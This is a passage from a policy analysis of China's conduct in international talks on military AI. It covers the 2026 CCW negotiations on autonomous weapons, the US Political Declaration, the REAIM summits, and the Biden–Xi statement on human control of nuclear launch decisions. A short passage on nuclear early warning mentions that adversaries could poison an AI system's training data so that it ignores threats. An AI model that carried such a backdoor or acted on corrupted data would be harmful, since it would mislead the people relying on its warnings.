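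In January 2026 the chair removed wording that defined "lethal" from the section describing LAWS, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). Lethality plays a large part in China's definition. The chair also restored "identify" to the list of things a weapon must do by itself, alongside selecting and engaging a target. Several observers feared that this could exclude weapons that select and attack targets a person has already identified. The chair added a subparagraph to prevent that.

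Some observers also criticized the draft's wording on machine learning, which asked states to make sure that a weapon could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention. This would allow smaller changes, and many small changes could take a system far from its original instructions. Of all the passages under discussion, this one came closest to addressing a fear that China's papers had described since 2018, that a machine might exceed what people expect of it. A Chinese proposal to strengthen the passage would have been better evidence of concern about loss of control than any of China's votes, because it would have restricted weapons that do not meet China's other four conditions.

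The final session opened on August 31, 2026, with about 30 hours of meeting time left. The draft described a LAWS as weapons combined with "functionally integrated" components that together need no operator to find and attack a target. In den Bosch said that some delegations, which he did not name, still wanted to delete, move or rephrase "functionally integrated", add lethality and change how the draft described the system's characteristics. The request to add lethality matches China's definition, but this is not enough to attribute it to Beijing, because other governments had their own reasons to want a narrower text. South Africa openly asked for a weapon to "positively identify" its target.

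Brazil's delegate, speaking for 39 named parties to the CCW, called the draft text a sufficient basis for negotiations. The list included France, Germany and Pakistan, but not China. France and Germany have large arms industries, and Pakistan is one of China's closest military partners, so neither a large arms industry nor that partnership can by itself explain China's absence. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports more than 70 supporters by September 4, up from the 42 countries that had joined a similar statement a year earlier.

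Joining Brazil would have meant accepting the text as good enough to negotiate from, a step that China's formula postponed. China did help the process in smaller ways. In den Bosch thanked it, along with Australia, Germany, the Philippines, Slovenia and the Netherlands, for funding a program that brought delegates to the session. The contribution cost China little and does not commit it to anything on weapons.

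The session overran by a day, and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreed text on September 5, AFP reported. Løvold describes the adopted report as heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia for weakening it, without accusing China.

The agreement largely met one of China's two conditions, a working characterization of the weapons. The other, the scope of regulation, remained open, and in November states were still arguing over whether to mention prohibitions at all. If China's conditions were sincere, after September it should have moved closer to supporting negotiations, though not necessarily to full support.

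### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026. Before it opened, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible for the new mandate, proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted twenty-five days and a draft in 2027.

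About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. The United States instead proposed a five-year process toward a non-binding text, which would have kept the issue in Geneva until about 2031.

Russia's resistance began with procedure. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the conference's opening day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). In August, Russia had already told the GGE that it accepted the arrangements for non-governmental groups only on the understanding that they would make no accusations against states.

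By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the treaty proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate", the phrase that had governed the GGE's work since 2023, appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday a compromise text introduced a "framework protocol", although Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what one was. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Early on Saturday, after the majority had given up one phrase after another, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

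The parties have two more years to draft the text. They did not decide whether it will be binding, and any party can still refuse to make it a protocol. Reuters described the outcome as an agreement on talks aimed at regulation by 2028, and Løvold described it as a failure to begin negotiations. Both descriptions are fair, because the conference set a timetable without deciding what the talks should produce.

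China played a quiet part in all this. The summary of the Guardian's reporting on Bot Mutiny listed it among states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. A supporter presses others to agree, while a willing state waits to see whether they do. China's formula makes the second position more likely, as does Løvold's account of the final hours, which describes the Russian and American objections in detail and quotes Pakistan but doesn't mention China. His organization campaigns for a treaty, so he had good reason to report it if China had urged Russia to give way. But the last drafting sessions were closed, and he may not have known about every intervention.

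### Conviction, delay or the comfort of letting others block

Several facts support the view that China sincerely wants a treaty. Its diplomats have said on and off for a decade that they could accept a binding rule, which the United States and Russia still oppose. China did not block the September text, although its description of LAWS was much broader than China's own definition. China's reported position in November was also more favorable than its paper of a year earlier, and the change came soon after states had met one of its conditions.

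The steps China did not take are harder to reconcile with a sincere desire for a treaty. It could have voted for a non-binding resolution that sent the work to its preferred forum, joined Pakistan and Germany in calling the draft good enough, or spelled out what would make the conditions mature. Any of these would have made a later refusal more embarrassing, but a government that badly wanted a treaty should have accepted that risk.

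Deliberate delay would explain these omissions, since a military that is behind benefits from a treaty that arrives after it has caught up. China's conditions would also suit a government seeking delay, because they are reasonable in principle and have no date attached. Delay explains November 2026 less well. The American proposal offered five more years and a non-binding result, so a government that mainly wanted to gain time had good reason to back it, but the Guardian's list put China on the other side.

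The remaining possibility is that China sounds agreeable because it expects Russia and the United States to block a treaty anyway. If so, its support should be warmer where another state is sure to stop the process and cooler where none can. This fits the record, since China abstained in the General Assembly, where the majority wins, but sounded open to a protocol at the CCW talks in Geneva, where Russia had objected from the opening day. However, China's stated preference for the CCW would produce the same pattern, so the contrast does not prove that China was relying on Russia to block a treaty.

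These explanations are also compatible. Most likely, Beijing could accept a narrow treaty and would like one that restrained the United States, but will not do much to get one. Because Russia and the United States oppose a treaty, Beijing does not have to decide how broad a treaty it would sign.

That reading is compatible with almost any belief about catastrophic AI risk. A leadership that feared losing control of AI might still see little use in a forum of 128 states that discusses drones and munitions, and might prefer to deal with Washington directly. A leadership without that fear might favor a treaty on autonomous weapons to slow American weapons programs. The likelihood ratio for the UN record is therefore close to 1. China's abstentions lower it slightly and its reported willingness to accept a protocol raises it slightly, but neither deserves much weight because Russia's opposition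 was so predictable.

A harder test may come if the treaty's supporters leave the CCW. Løvold writes that states serious about the harm from AI weapons will now have to pursue rules elsewhere, as others did with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. China, Russia and the United States stayed out of both of those treaties. Outside the CCW, a Russian veto would no longer spare China from choosing, but China could justify staying out by insisting that the CCW is the most appropriate forum. Joining would be a credible signal of concern, because a treaty written by the states behind Brazil's statement would almost certainly cover weapons that China's five conditions leave alone.

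## The US Political Declaration and China's refusal to endorse it

The UN talks concern weapons that choose their own targets. Armies also use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations and pick officers for promotion. In February 2023 the United States proposed principles for all of these uses. China had published its own principles for military AI fourteen months earlier. The two sets have much in common, but China has not endorsed the American one.

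### What endorsing states promise

The US State Department released the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on February 16, 2023, in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The State Department (2023) told the news site Breaking Defense that the declaration complemented the GGE's work in Geneva but was independent of it, because the GGE deals only with weapons.

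The current text of the Declaration dates from November 2023. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) contains the text and a commentary. Only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped develop the Declaration; Chris Jenks is a law professor who advises the US Army. Under the Declaration's ten measures, states should comply with humanitarian law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, reduce unintended bias, test systems throughout their lives, train the people who use them, and be able to shut down a system that misbehaves.

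Under most of the measures, states should use "appropriate" care, testing and safeguards, and each government decides what is appropriate. Steene and Jenks explain that a safeguard should match the damage a failure could do, and give the example of AI that monitors a space rocket and can destroy it faster than a person could. They also explain that a state should make its methods open to audit by its own defense personnel, not outsiders. A military could therefore comply without disclosing anything to a rival.

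Endorsing states also promise to announce their commitment, release "appropriate information" about how they are carrying it out, keep talking with the other endorsers and encourage more governments to adopt the measures. By endorsing, China would have promised to help promote a text that American officials wrote.

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons disliked the Declaration for a different reason. An official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and thought Washington was trying to undermine the effort to negotiate binding rules, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*.

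No other government publicly endorsed the February version. On November 1, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration. Less than two weeks later, Wang reported 45 in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. By March 2024 the number was 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). That month the State Department brought together 161 participants from 60 countries, and the endorsing states planned three working groups. Stokes and Remler gave almost the same count in May 2026, so the list had hardly grown in two years.

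The Declaration's standing under the Trump administration is unclear. Stokes and Remler treated it as still active, but three months before they wrote, the administration had declined to sign a similar text at a summit in Spain.

### The missing clause on nuclear weapons

One of the twelve sets of practices in the February 2023 version concerned nuclear weapons. States were to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warning data on which leaders would act.

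The American journal's note called this clause the Declaration's one significant innovation, because the rest restated Pentagon and NATO principles. The clause was new only to this kind of document, since the United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022 in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The United States dropped the clause in November 2023. None of the ten measures in the text that Steene and Jenks published mentions nuclear weapons, and the two do not comment on the change. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) confirms the removal and urges Washington to "push for consensus on the nuclear norms". The recommendation suggests that some other governments had not been ready to accept those norms.

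From November 2023, a government could endorse the Declaration without promising anything about nuclear weapons, so any objection China had to the nuclear clause cannot explain why it stayed out afterward.

### What China did and said

China's delegation was in The Hague on the day the US launched the Declaration. Its head, Ambassador Tan Jian, spoke against using AI to pursue "absolute military advantage and hegemony" and urged governments to act through the UN, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023). TechSpot reported that Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, invited all states to join and said Washington was open to engagement with any interested country. Tan's reported remarks do not mention the Declaration.

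On November 30, 2023, soon after dozens of governments had endorsed the US declaration, a reporter asked China's defense ministry about a possible US–China understanding on military AI. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* reproduces the full reply. The spokesperson, Wu Qian, pointed to China's papers at the UN and to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced that October. He called on major powers to be prudent and said that weapon systems should always remain under human control. He did not mention the US declaration.

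The foreign ministry's list of its papers on AI, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, has no entry on the Declaration between the Declaration's launch and September 2025. China has therefore ignored an open invitation rather than rejected it. "Refusal" is fair shorthand, as long as it does not imply that Beijing gave reasons.

China came closest to giving an official reason for not endorsing the Declaration in a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025). The paper objected to "discriminatory and exclusive rules, standards, and codes of conduct" formulated by "certain country blocs" and argued that such rules cannot replace universal norms. The objection fits the Declaration well, but it covers outer space and cyberspace as well as AI, and the paper names no specific document.

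### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

Each REAIM summit has ended in a non-binding document that governments may endorse. The hosts and the wording changed from one summit to the next, so comparing the documents helps to explain China's position.

| Document | Endorsers, by the host's count | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
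| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

News reports counted 60 or more signatories in The Hague, but the list that the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published has 57 names, including China and the United States. The Call to Action asked little of them. According to Courthouse News, it called on countries to make sure that people "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using AI in the military. It also invited governments to write national strategies and continue discussions. South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reported that critics complained the call did not address AI-guided drones or the risk that AI could escalate a conflict.

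The Seoul document went further. In the words of the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, whom DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* quoted, governments were "getting more towards action". It also revived the nuclear language. Fortune (2024) quoted its call to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning nuclear weapons employment. China had already refused to commit to limits in this area, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, which cites the White House. (Xi accepted a narrower formula with Biden two months later.)

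South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) says that 61 countries supported the summit document but does not name them. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), citing the same ministry, lists the United States among the 61. China sent a delegation and attended the ministerial dialogue but chose not to support the document. This was closer to a refusal than its silence on the Declaration, since Chinese officials were at the summit when it adopted the document.

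A reporter asked the foreign ministry about the summit the next day. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), the spokesperson listed China's principles, said they had been well recognized by other parties, and did not explain why China had not endorsed the text. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) accused Reuters and other foreign media of having "hyped" the matter, but did not dispute the facts. About thirty governments had attended without endorsing the text. They included India and Israel, according to Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*.

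Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at the A Coruña summit. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that 35 of the 85 participating countries had signed when the summit ended. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Ukraine and Pakistan. Several delegates blamed the limited support on tension between Washington and its European allies, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* reports that Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted.

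China's delegate, Li Chijiang, restated his government's principles. He asked countries to abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and said that China would not join an AI arms race and would continue to build AI into its armed forces.

### The Declaration beside China's own principles

In December 2021, Ambassador Li Song presented China's principles to the CCW's review conference. The principles appear in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The 2025 white paper covers the same subject more briefly. The table compares both with the ten measures of the November 2023 Declaration.

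| Declaration | China's 2021 position paper | China's 2025 white paper |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adopt principles for responsible military AI | Observe ethical norms | Strengthen military ethics education |
| B. Comply with humanitarian law and protect civilians | Comply with humanitarian law and reduce collateral casualties | Comply with humanitarian law |
| C. Senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Regulate by tier and category | No equivalent |
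| D. Minimize unintended bias | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| E. Personnel take appropriate care | Develop and use AI prudently | Develop and use AI prudently |
| F. Methods and data that defense personnel can audit | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| G. Train users and counter overreliance on machines | Train operators | Strengthen security education |
| H. Give each system a well-defined use | No equivalent | No equivalent |
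| I. Test throughout a system's life and monitor systems that keep learning | Improve assessment of AI security | Set up quality control |
| J. Detect failures and be able to deactivate systems | Keep weapons under human control and try to ensure people can suspend them at any time | Keep weapons under human control and set up a risk response mechanism |

The two governments agree on humanitarian law, care, training and the need to be able to stop a machine. Nothing in the Declaration contradicts China's principles. Where China has no equivalent, the American measure is usually a management practice that the Pentagon had already adopted. Steene and Jenks trace the measure on bias, for example, to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. China's silence on such practices need not mean it opposes them. In an April 2025 submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International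 Peace and Security*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposed testing systems according to their level of risk.

China's wording on human control is stronger than the Declaration's. The Declaration refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control", but none of its measures requires a person to control a weapon. China wrote in 2021 that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". The word "relevant" leaves room for exceptions, and the white paper omits the passage about suspending weapons at any time. Even so, China could have used this difference to criticize the Declaration as too weak, and it did not.

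China also described the danger in graver terms than the United States did. Its 2021 paper mentions preventing "serious harms or even disasters caused by military applications of AI to mankind", miscalculation, and the escalation of conflicts. The Declaration's measures address accidents and unintended behavior in more technical language. Judged by wording alone, China would seem more concerned about catastrophic AI risk than the United States.

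The largest difference is in what a country may try to achieve with AI. In 2021, China called on countries, "especially major countries", to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". The South China Morning Post gave Li Song's spoken version as "absolute military superiority". The white paper accuses "a certain country", clearly the United States, of seeking absolute strategic superiority, but doesn't use the phrase in its passage on AI. The Declaration has no similar provision. One of its stated goals is to preserve states' ability to develop and use military AI responsibly, and it sets no limit on how far ahead any state may get.

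Under the American text, an army is responsible if it builds, tests and supervises its systems well, however dominant they make it, whereas the Chinese text treats dominance itself as the problem. A principle against absolute advantage mostly constrains the leading country, which is not China. In its 2021 paper, China also opposes using AI advantages to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. Beijing would presumably apply this to American forces defending Taiwan, which it claims as its territory.

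In 2021 China also demanded that countries "remove man-made barriers in the field of science and technology", and the white paper repeats this in similar words. The barriers are mainly American export controls. No US administration since 2022 could easily have endorsed either clause, so the United States had about as much reason to reject China's principles as China had to ignore the Declaration.

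### Sponsor or content

The simplest explanation for why China did not endorse the Declaration is that it was mainly an American text. US officials based it largely on US policies, and Steene and Jenks credit two US departments, "along with allies and partners", with producing it. China had no part in writing the Declaration and would have had to promote it after endorsing it. A government that calls for universal rules under the UN could not easily promote its main rival's text.

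But American authorship doesn't explain why China did not support the documents in Seoul or A Coruña. The United States hosted neither meeting and did not sign the second document. China may see the REAIM series as a Western club, since all three hosts are American allies, but it endorsed the Dutch text, so a Western host was not always an obstacle.

Export controls fail to explain the refusal for the same reason. On February 10, 2023, a Chinese state television reporter asked about an agreement to extend American chip controls to Japanese and Dutch companies, and spokesperson Mao Ning condemned Washington's "long-arm jurisdiction" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 10, 2023*, 2023). Six days later, China endorsed the Call to Action at a summit hosted by the Dutch government. The chip dispute may have made an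 American text less attractive, but it did not stop China from joining a Dutch one.

Concern that the Declaration would legitimize military AI probably does not explain China's refusal either. Campaigners who want a treaty raise that objection, but China's 2021 paper assumes that countries will go on "developing advanced weapon systems", and Li Chijiang described the spread of AI through armed forces as a major worldwide trend.

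China endorsed the Call to Action and, according to its white paper, has signed or ratified more than twenty multilateral arms control treaties. The suggestion by Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, that Beijing is generally opposed to signing on is therefore too broad. He made it after the Seoul summit, in a Fox News report that WZDM carried.

China's record fits better with a wish to keep its military options open. Analysts told Wang in 2023 that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limits on its military. Jin Liang, a reporter for the official newspaper *Beijing Daily*, made a similar point about A Coruña. According to Geopolitechs, Jin wrote that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy military AI. Jin added that principles such as "responsible use" were vague and that the text did nothing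 to offset the advantages of countries that had moved first. Jin was not speaking for the government, but official newspapers rarely invent motives for the government that would embarrass it.

This explanation accounts for all four decisions, because China endorsed only the vaguest text. Its weakness is that the Declaration limits very little. Nobody checks compliance, the key word in most of the measures is "appropriate", and the United States has fielded AI quickly while endorsing the Declaration. The PLA could probably have accepted nine of the ten measures without canceling any programs. It might have objected more to the promise to publish information about implementation.

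US sponsorship was most likely enough to keep China from endorsing the Declaration, whatever it contained. If the UN had proposed the same ten measures, China would probably have supported many of them, perhaps after adding language against military dominance, but it would have been slower to accept the nuclear clause.

On this reading, China's refusal to endorse the declaration is almost no evidence of whether its leaders fear catastrophic AI risk. Leaders who did not fear it would have stayed out, but even leaders who did would have had little reason to show it by joining a US-led initiative.

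Measure I is more informative because it comes closer than any other part of the Declaration to the fear that AI could develop beyond human control. Under it, a state whose military AI keeps learning after deployment should monitor the system to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. China could have included this in its own documents without endorsing the Declaration, and its diplomats already knew the idea, since its CCW papers had mentioned weapons that evolve beyond human expectations. Neither its April 2025 submission to the UN nor the white paper's passage on military AI includes the measure. Both texts are short and cover general principles, so the omission is only weak evidence that this fear has little influence on Chinese policy.

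Chinese officials sometimes warn about losing control of military technology. In March 2026, a defense ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said that weapon systems must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway", in the wording of China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. The remark could reflect worry about runaway machines or only a wish to criticize the United States.

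## The November 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear use decisions

On November 16, 2024, two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul summit's document, Xi met Biden in Lima and agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Most of China's positions on military AI come from diplomats and ministries, but Xi took this one himself, so it is more direct evidence of top leaders' views than a UN vote.

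### The wording in English and Chinese

The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting, or readouts, rather than a joint text. According to the White House readout, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Han and Yang's report for Xinhua, the state news agency, contains a matching Chinese phrase, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which literally means "should maintain human control of the decision on the use of nuclear weapons". The Chinese grammar would also allow "should maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", which refers to a choice already made. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English version, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), confirms the first reading, because it matches the American sentence except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead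 of affirming it.

The English and Chinese versions of the sentence are the same in substance. Both use a verb for keeping something as it is, "maintain" in English and 维持 in Chinese. Neither government presented the sentence as a new restraint on its forces.

The readouts differ more in the surrounding text. According to the White House, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed the need to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". The main Chinese readout omits both points in its Chinese and English versions. On AI, it includes only international cooperation, "AI for good for all" and the nuclear sentence.

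About three and a half hours after that readout, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted a second text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). In it, the spokesperson listed both missing points among the meeting's "common understandings", in nearly the American wording. China had thus accepted the language on AI risk and was willing to publish it, so leaving it out of the account that Xinhua distributed in Chinese was probably a choice about emphasis.

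The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, saw a sign of Chinese reluctance in the nuclear line coming last in the main body of the readout. This is weak evidence, because the readout gives Xi's remarks first, then Biden's, then whatever the two agreed on, so any joint point would have come near the end.

Neither government's sentence contains the words "artificial intelligence". The context shows that AI is meant, and Xinhua's short English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), added "instead of AI". Read literally, the sentence also rules out a launch by simple automatic rules that nobody would call AI. News coverage tended to broaden it in a different way. GZERO Media's headline, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, suggests a ban on AI in nuclear weapons, which neither president agreed to.

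### How the two governments got there

The 2022 joint commitment by the United States, Britain and France already covered the steps that inform and carry out a nuclear decision. In early May 2024, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

On May 14, 2024, the two governments met in Geneva for their first official talks on AI. Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at their meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side, which protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. VOV World (2024) reported that the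 talks are not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions. No second round took place before Biden left office.

Two months later, on July 17, China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended consultations with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, the previous November. The suspension had nothing to do with AI, but it shows how readily Beijing gives up nuclear talks over other disputes.

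Both channels were idle, so the sentence probably came out of contacts between Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, whom Sullivan visited in Beijing that August. GZERO Media notes that the Biden administration wrote its own prohibition into a national security memo in October. The accompanying rules covered actions that inform and carry out the president's decision, so they were broader than the sentence Xi accepted a month later.

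According to the White House transcript of Sullivan's press briefing in Lima after the meeting, a reporter asked him how dangerous the situation addressed by the agreement was. He answered that "you need to start somewhere" and that he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces".

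Another reporter pointed out that China had refused to sign the Seoul text and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing. When pressed, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He said he was not predicting further steps, and that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurances that it would carry the agreement forward.

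The briefing shows that the Americans wanted the agreement more than China did and valued it mainly as a beginning. It doesn't explain why China agreed. One likely reason is that China was being asked for less. Governments that endorsed the Seoul document accepted human control over all the actions around a nuclear decision, while in Lima Xi accepted it only for the decision itself. The setting also suited China better, because a statement by two presidents treats China as an equal, while the Seoul document came from a series of summits hosted by American allies. Biden also had only two months left in office, so if Beijing had been withholding its consent to win concessions from him, it had little time left to get them.

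### What the sentence covers

A decision to use nuclear weapons is one step in a chain of events, and AI could do some of the work at every step. Satellites and radars pick up what may be missiles. Officers and computers work out whether an attack is under way, where it came from and how large it is. Planners offer the leader a set of responses. The leader decides, and a network carries the order to the crews.

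The table compares the Biden–Xi sentence with the 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France, and with General Assembly resolution 80/23 of December 2025 on AI in nuclear command.

| Step | A possible use of AI | Xi–Biden sentence | 2022 three-power pledge | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a launch | Classify heat signals from satellites | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision | Covered |
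| Assess the attack | Combine sensor data into a probability | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision | Covered |
| Plan a response | Propose weapons and targets | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision | Covered |
| Decide | Order or withhold a launch | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Send the order | Route it through damaged networks | Not clearly covered | Covered if critical to carrying out the decision | Covered |

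The steps before a decision to use nuclear weapons matter a great deal. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be false and told his superiors so. Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and he had no authority to launch anything. A government could give that job to software without violating the Biden–Xi statement.

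Suppose an AI warning system catches 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, then over a million days the system will detect about one real attack and give about 100 false alarms, so an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of an attack is one in a thousand, that rises to about 91 percent. The leader therefore has to judge the political situation as well as the machine. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, point out that there is little data for training or testing AI in nuclear command, and that such a system may do well in simulations and still struggle in actual operations.

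They describe other ways a person could be in charge and still decide badly. An enemy could corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats. The system's fast output could leave less time to deliberate or to call the other side. Officers under pressure may also trust a recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion.

The word "decision" in the Biden–Xi statement is unclear. A leader might order in advance that missiles launch if sensors confirm a hundred incoming warheads. A person would have made that decision, perhaps months earlier, but nobody would decide on the day. Most readers would call this a breach of the statement, although a lawyer could argue otherwise. Weapons that travel for a long time raise a similar problem. Russia is testing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that could carry a warhead across an ocean. If a crew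 releases such a weapon and its software chooses the target days later, it is unclear who has decided to use it.

Biden and Xi neither defined human control nor set up a way to verify it. Satellites can count missile silos but can't show what software sorts a country's warning data, and an engineer can replace that software overnight. A rival has almost no chance of confirming that an AI model inside another state's nuclear command system is sound. RSIS notes that states design these systems to be isolated and opaque, so even their owners must work to confirm this.

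The presidents also did not create a working group or set a date for further talks. The two governments did not discuss controlling military AI again until the Trump–Xi summits of 2026.

### China's nuclear posture

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, and its November 2025 white paper on arms control repeats the promise. For decades its nuclear forces were consistent with that promise. China kept no more than a few hundred warheads, stored most of them away from their missiles, and reserved the authority to use them for the Central Military Commission, the Party's top military body, which Xi now chairs. It planned to survive an attack and then strike back.

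A country that plans to retaliate only after the enemy's warheads have landed has little use for a machine that makes launch decisions, because it doesn't need to act within minutes. China's leaders also want very few people to have the power to order a launch. Under that posture, Xi gave up nothing by promising to keep the decision under human control.

The posture has been changing, however. The Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. At a First Committee meeting in November 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate called this the largest nuclear buildup since the end of the Cold War and complained that it was opaque. (The United States is hardly neutral on this subject, but independent researchers have also found roughly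 300 new missile silos in China's northern deserts.)

Silos don't move, so an enemy can aim at them, and a country that depends on them has an incentive to launch before incoming warheads arrive. The Pentagon says the PLA is working toward this kind of response, called "early warning counterstrike". China's government has not confirmed the change and maintains that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level it needs.

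A missile takes about half an hour to fly from the American Midwest to China, and one from a submarine can arrive sooner. If China wants to launch before impact, it must detect the attack, confirm it, reach Xi and send the order within that time. This makes AI more attractive for early warning and communications, which the Biden–Xi statement does not cover. Under the statement, Xi would still decide whether to launch, but he would have perhaps ten minutes and would depend on information from the warning system.

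Launching on warning also puts China's no-first-use promise at risk. Chinese strategists can argue that launching while enemy missiles are in the air is retaliation, but if the warning is false, China has started a nuclear war by mistake. China's leaders therefore have a stronger reason to fear errors in early warning than they did when they planned to wait for an attack to land. That could make them careful about using AI there, or make them want AI that recognizes false alarms better than human operators do.

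### The 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command

Mexico gave governments a chance to go further than the Lima statement a year later, when it submitted the text that became UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to RSIS, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, urged the nuclear states to publish national policies affirming that principle, and put the subject on the First Committee's agenda for 2026.

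Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) reports votes of 115 to 8 in the committee and 118 to 9 in the Assembly, with 44 abstentions each time. China abstained, while the other four nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes voted no.

China's delegation explained its vote in the committee, and RSIS describes its reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear states, but those states made different arguments. Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. China could have held either view or both.

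Like China, India accepted human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons but did not support a broader rule on the systems around it. Its delegate told the committee that people would make any such decision by India, but abstained on the grounds that AI in nuclear command needed more study, might have positive effects and should not be stigmatized. Japan, which has no nuclear arsenal to protect, also abstained, because it wanted the text to balance risks and opportunities.

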